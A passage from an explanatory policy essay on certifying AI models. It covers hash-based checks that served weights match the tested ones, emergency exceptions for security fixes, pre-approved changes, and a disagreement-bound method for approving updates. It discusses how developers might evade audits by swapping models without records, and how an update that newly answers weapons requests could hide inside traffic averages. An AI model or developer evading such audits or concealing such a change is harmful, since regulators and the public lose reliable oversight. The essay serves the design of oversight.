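The proposal also argues that because AI models go out of date quickly, a developer that cheats on one certificate risks delays to the next model, on which its income will depend. This risk should discourage cheating that the regulator is likely to discover. It gives less protection against a swap that leaves no records, so the proposal relies on whistleblowers too. In the Volkswagen case, an employee defied supervisors' instructions in August 2015 and told regulators about the hidden software. Rewards can encourage people to come forward, and *Certified Safe* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

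More recent proposals rely more on technology. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions where a developer might want to conceal a change, and continuous outside testing to detect drift between formal audits. The two would work well together, because outside tests can cover services without attestation, and an unexplained alarm could give a regulator grounds to inspect. Neither method would determine which changes the developer may make. *Certified Safe* leaves that largely to its regulator.

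### Would strict identity delay security fixes?

Requiring strict identity avoids arguments about whether a change is "material", because comparing hashes is enough to check compliance. If the hashes match, the original test results still describe the served weights. The main objection is that a developer could not fix a dangerous flaw without first getting the new version tested. If testing took the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as adequate for most evaluations, attackers could exploit a known flaw for four weeks.

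The objection is decisive against a duty covering the entire configuration, because developers sometimes need to change filters within hours. If the duty covers only the weights, a developer can still tighten a filter, correct a system prompt or take a feature offline immediately. The developer can also return to an earlier tested version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Flaws that only new training can fix remain difficult.

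An emergency exception could let the developer release a repair before testing, provided it notifies the regulator and has the new version tested afterwards. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approach for fine-tuning that counters threats found after release. The developer tells the regulator what it plans, the model generally stays in service, and evaluators repeat a sample of the tests, chosen according to the size of the change. According to the proposal, such a change could itself be harmful, by accident or by design.

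Developers might call every update an emergency. A law could limit the emergency exception to repairs of a specific, documented flaw and end the exception after, say, 30 days unless the new version had passed its tests. It could also bar developers from combining the repair with other improvements, but this would be hard to enforce because one round of training can affect many abilities.

Pre-approved changes, like those in the FDA's plans for medical software, also avoid the delay. They suit routine repairs, such as retraining a model to refuse new variants of a known jailbreak. A fix for an unforeseen kind of attack would probably fall outside the plan and need the emergency route.

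A more radical alternative is to require evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, rather than that the two are identical. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, observes that two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. If they disagree on a share *ρ* of inputs, and the loss from a mistake is at most *B*, the average loss cannot have risen by more than *Bρ*. For answers that are simply right or wrong, *B* is 1.

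Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier disagree on 400 of 100,000 requests, or 0.4%. Accuracy across the 100,000 requests has then fallen by at most 0.4 percentage points, which would happen if the old version was right and the new one wrong in all 400 cases. If the duty allows accuracy to fall by one point, an auditor can approve the update, after allowing for sampling error, without anyone checking whether the answers are correct. If the versions disagree more often, people need to check only a sample of the disagreements.

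In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human checking. When checking was necessary, people had to check a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 when the answers were drawn from all the traffic. The auditor can also monitor the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which ordinary statistical tests do not allow.

The method is far from ready to certify a frontier chatbot. The language models in the experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters and performed classification tasks, and the guarantee does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to assess. Two versions of a chatbot will word almost every long answer differently, so their rate of disagreement would be close to 100% and the bound would be useless. A regulator might avoid this problem for refusals by using a fixed rule to classify each answer as "refused" or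 "complied".

An average over all traffic could also hide the change that matters most. If one request in 10,000 concerned weapons, and the new version answered all of these requests while the old one refused them, the two versions would disagree on only 0.01% of traffic, and the new one would easily pass with a tolerance of 1%. The regulator would have to compare the versions separately on dangerous requests, which the method allows, and set a much lower tolerance for them. Someone would also have to keep the old version working to make the comparison, which is another reason to preserve a reference copy.

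Checking by hash would work with all three alternatives. A law could require developers to serve only versions on a register. The register would record whether each version was entered after a full test, under an approved plan, as an emergency repair or through a comparison with an earlier version. Adding a hash takes minutes, so the register itself would not delay a repair. If an emergency entry expired before the new version passed its tests, the developer would have to return to a version still on the register, and auditors could check this by hash too.
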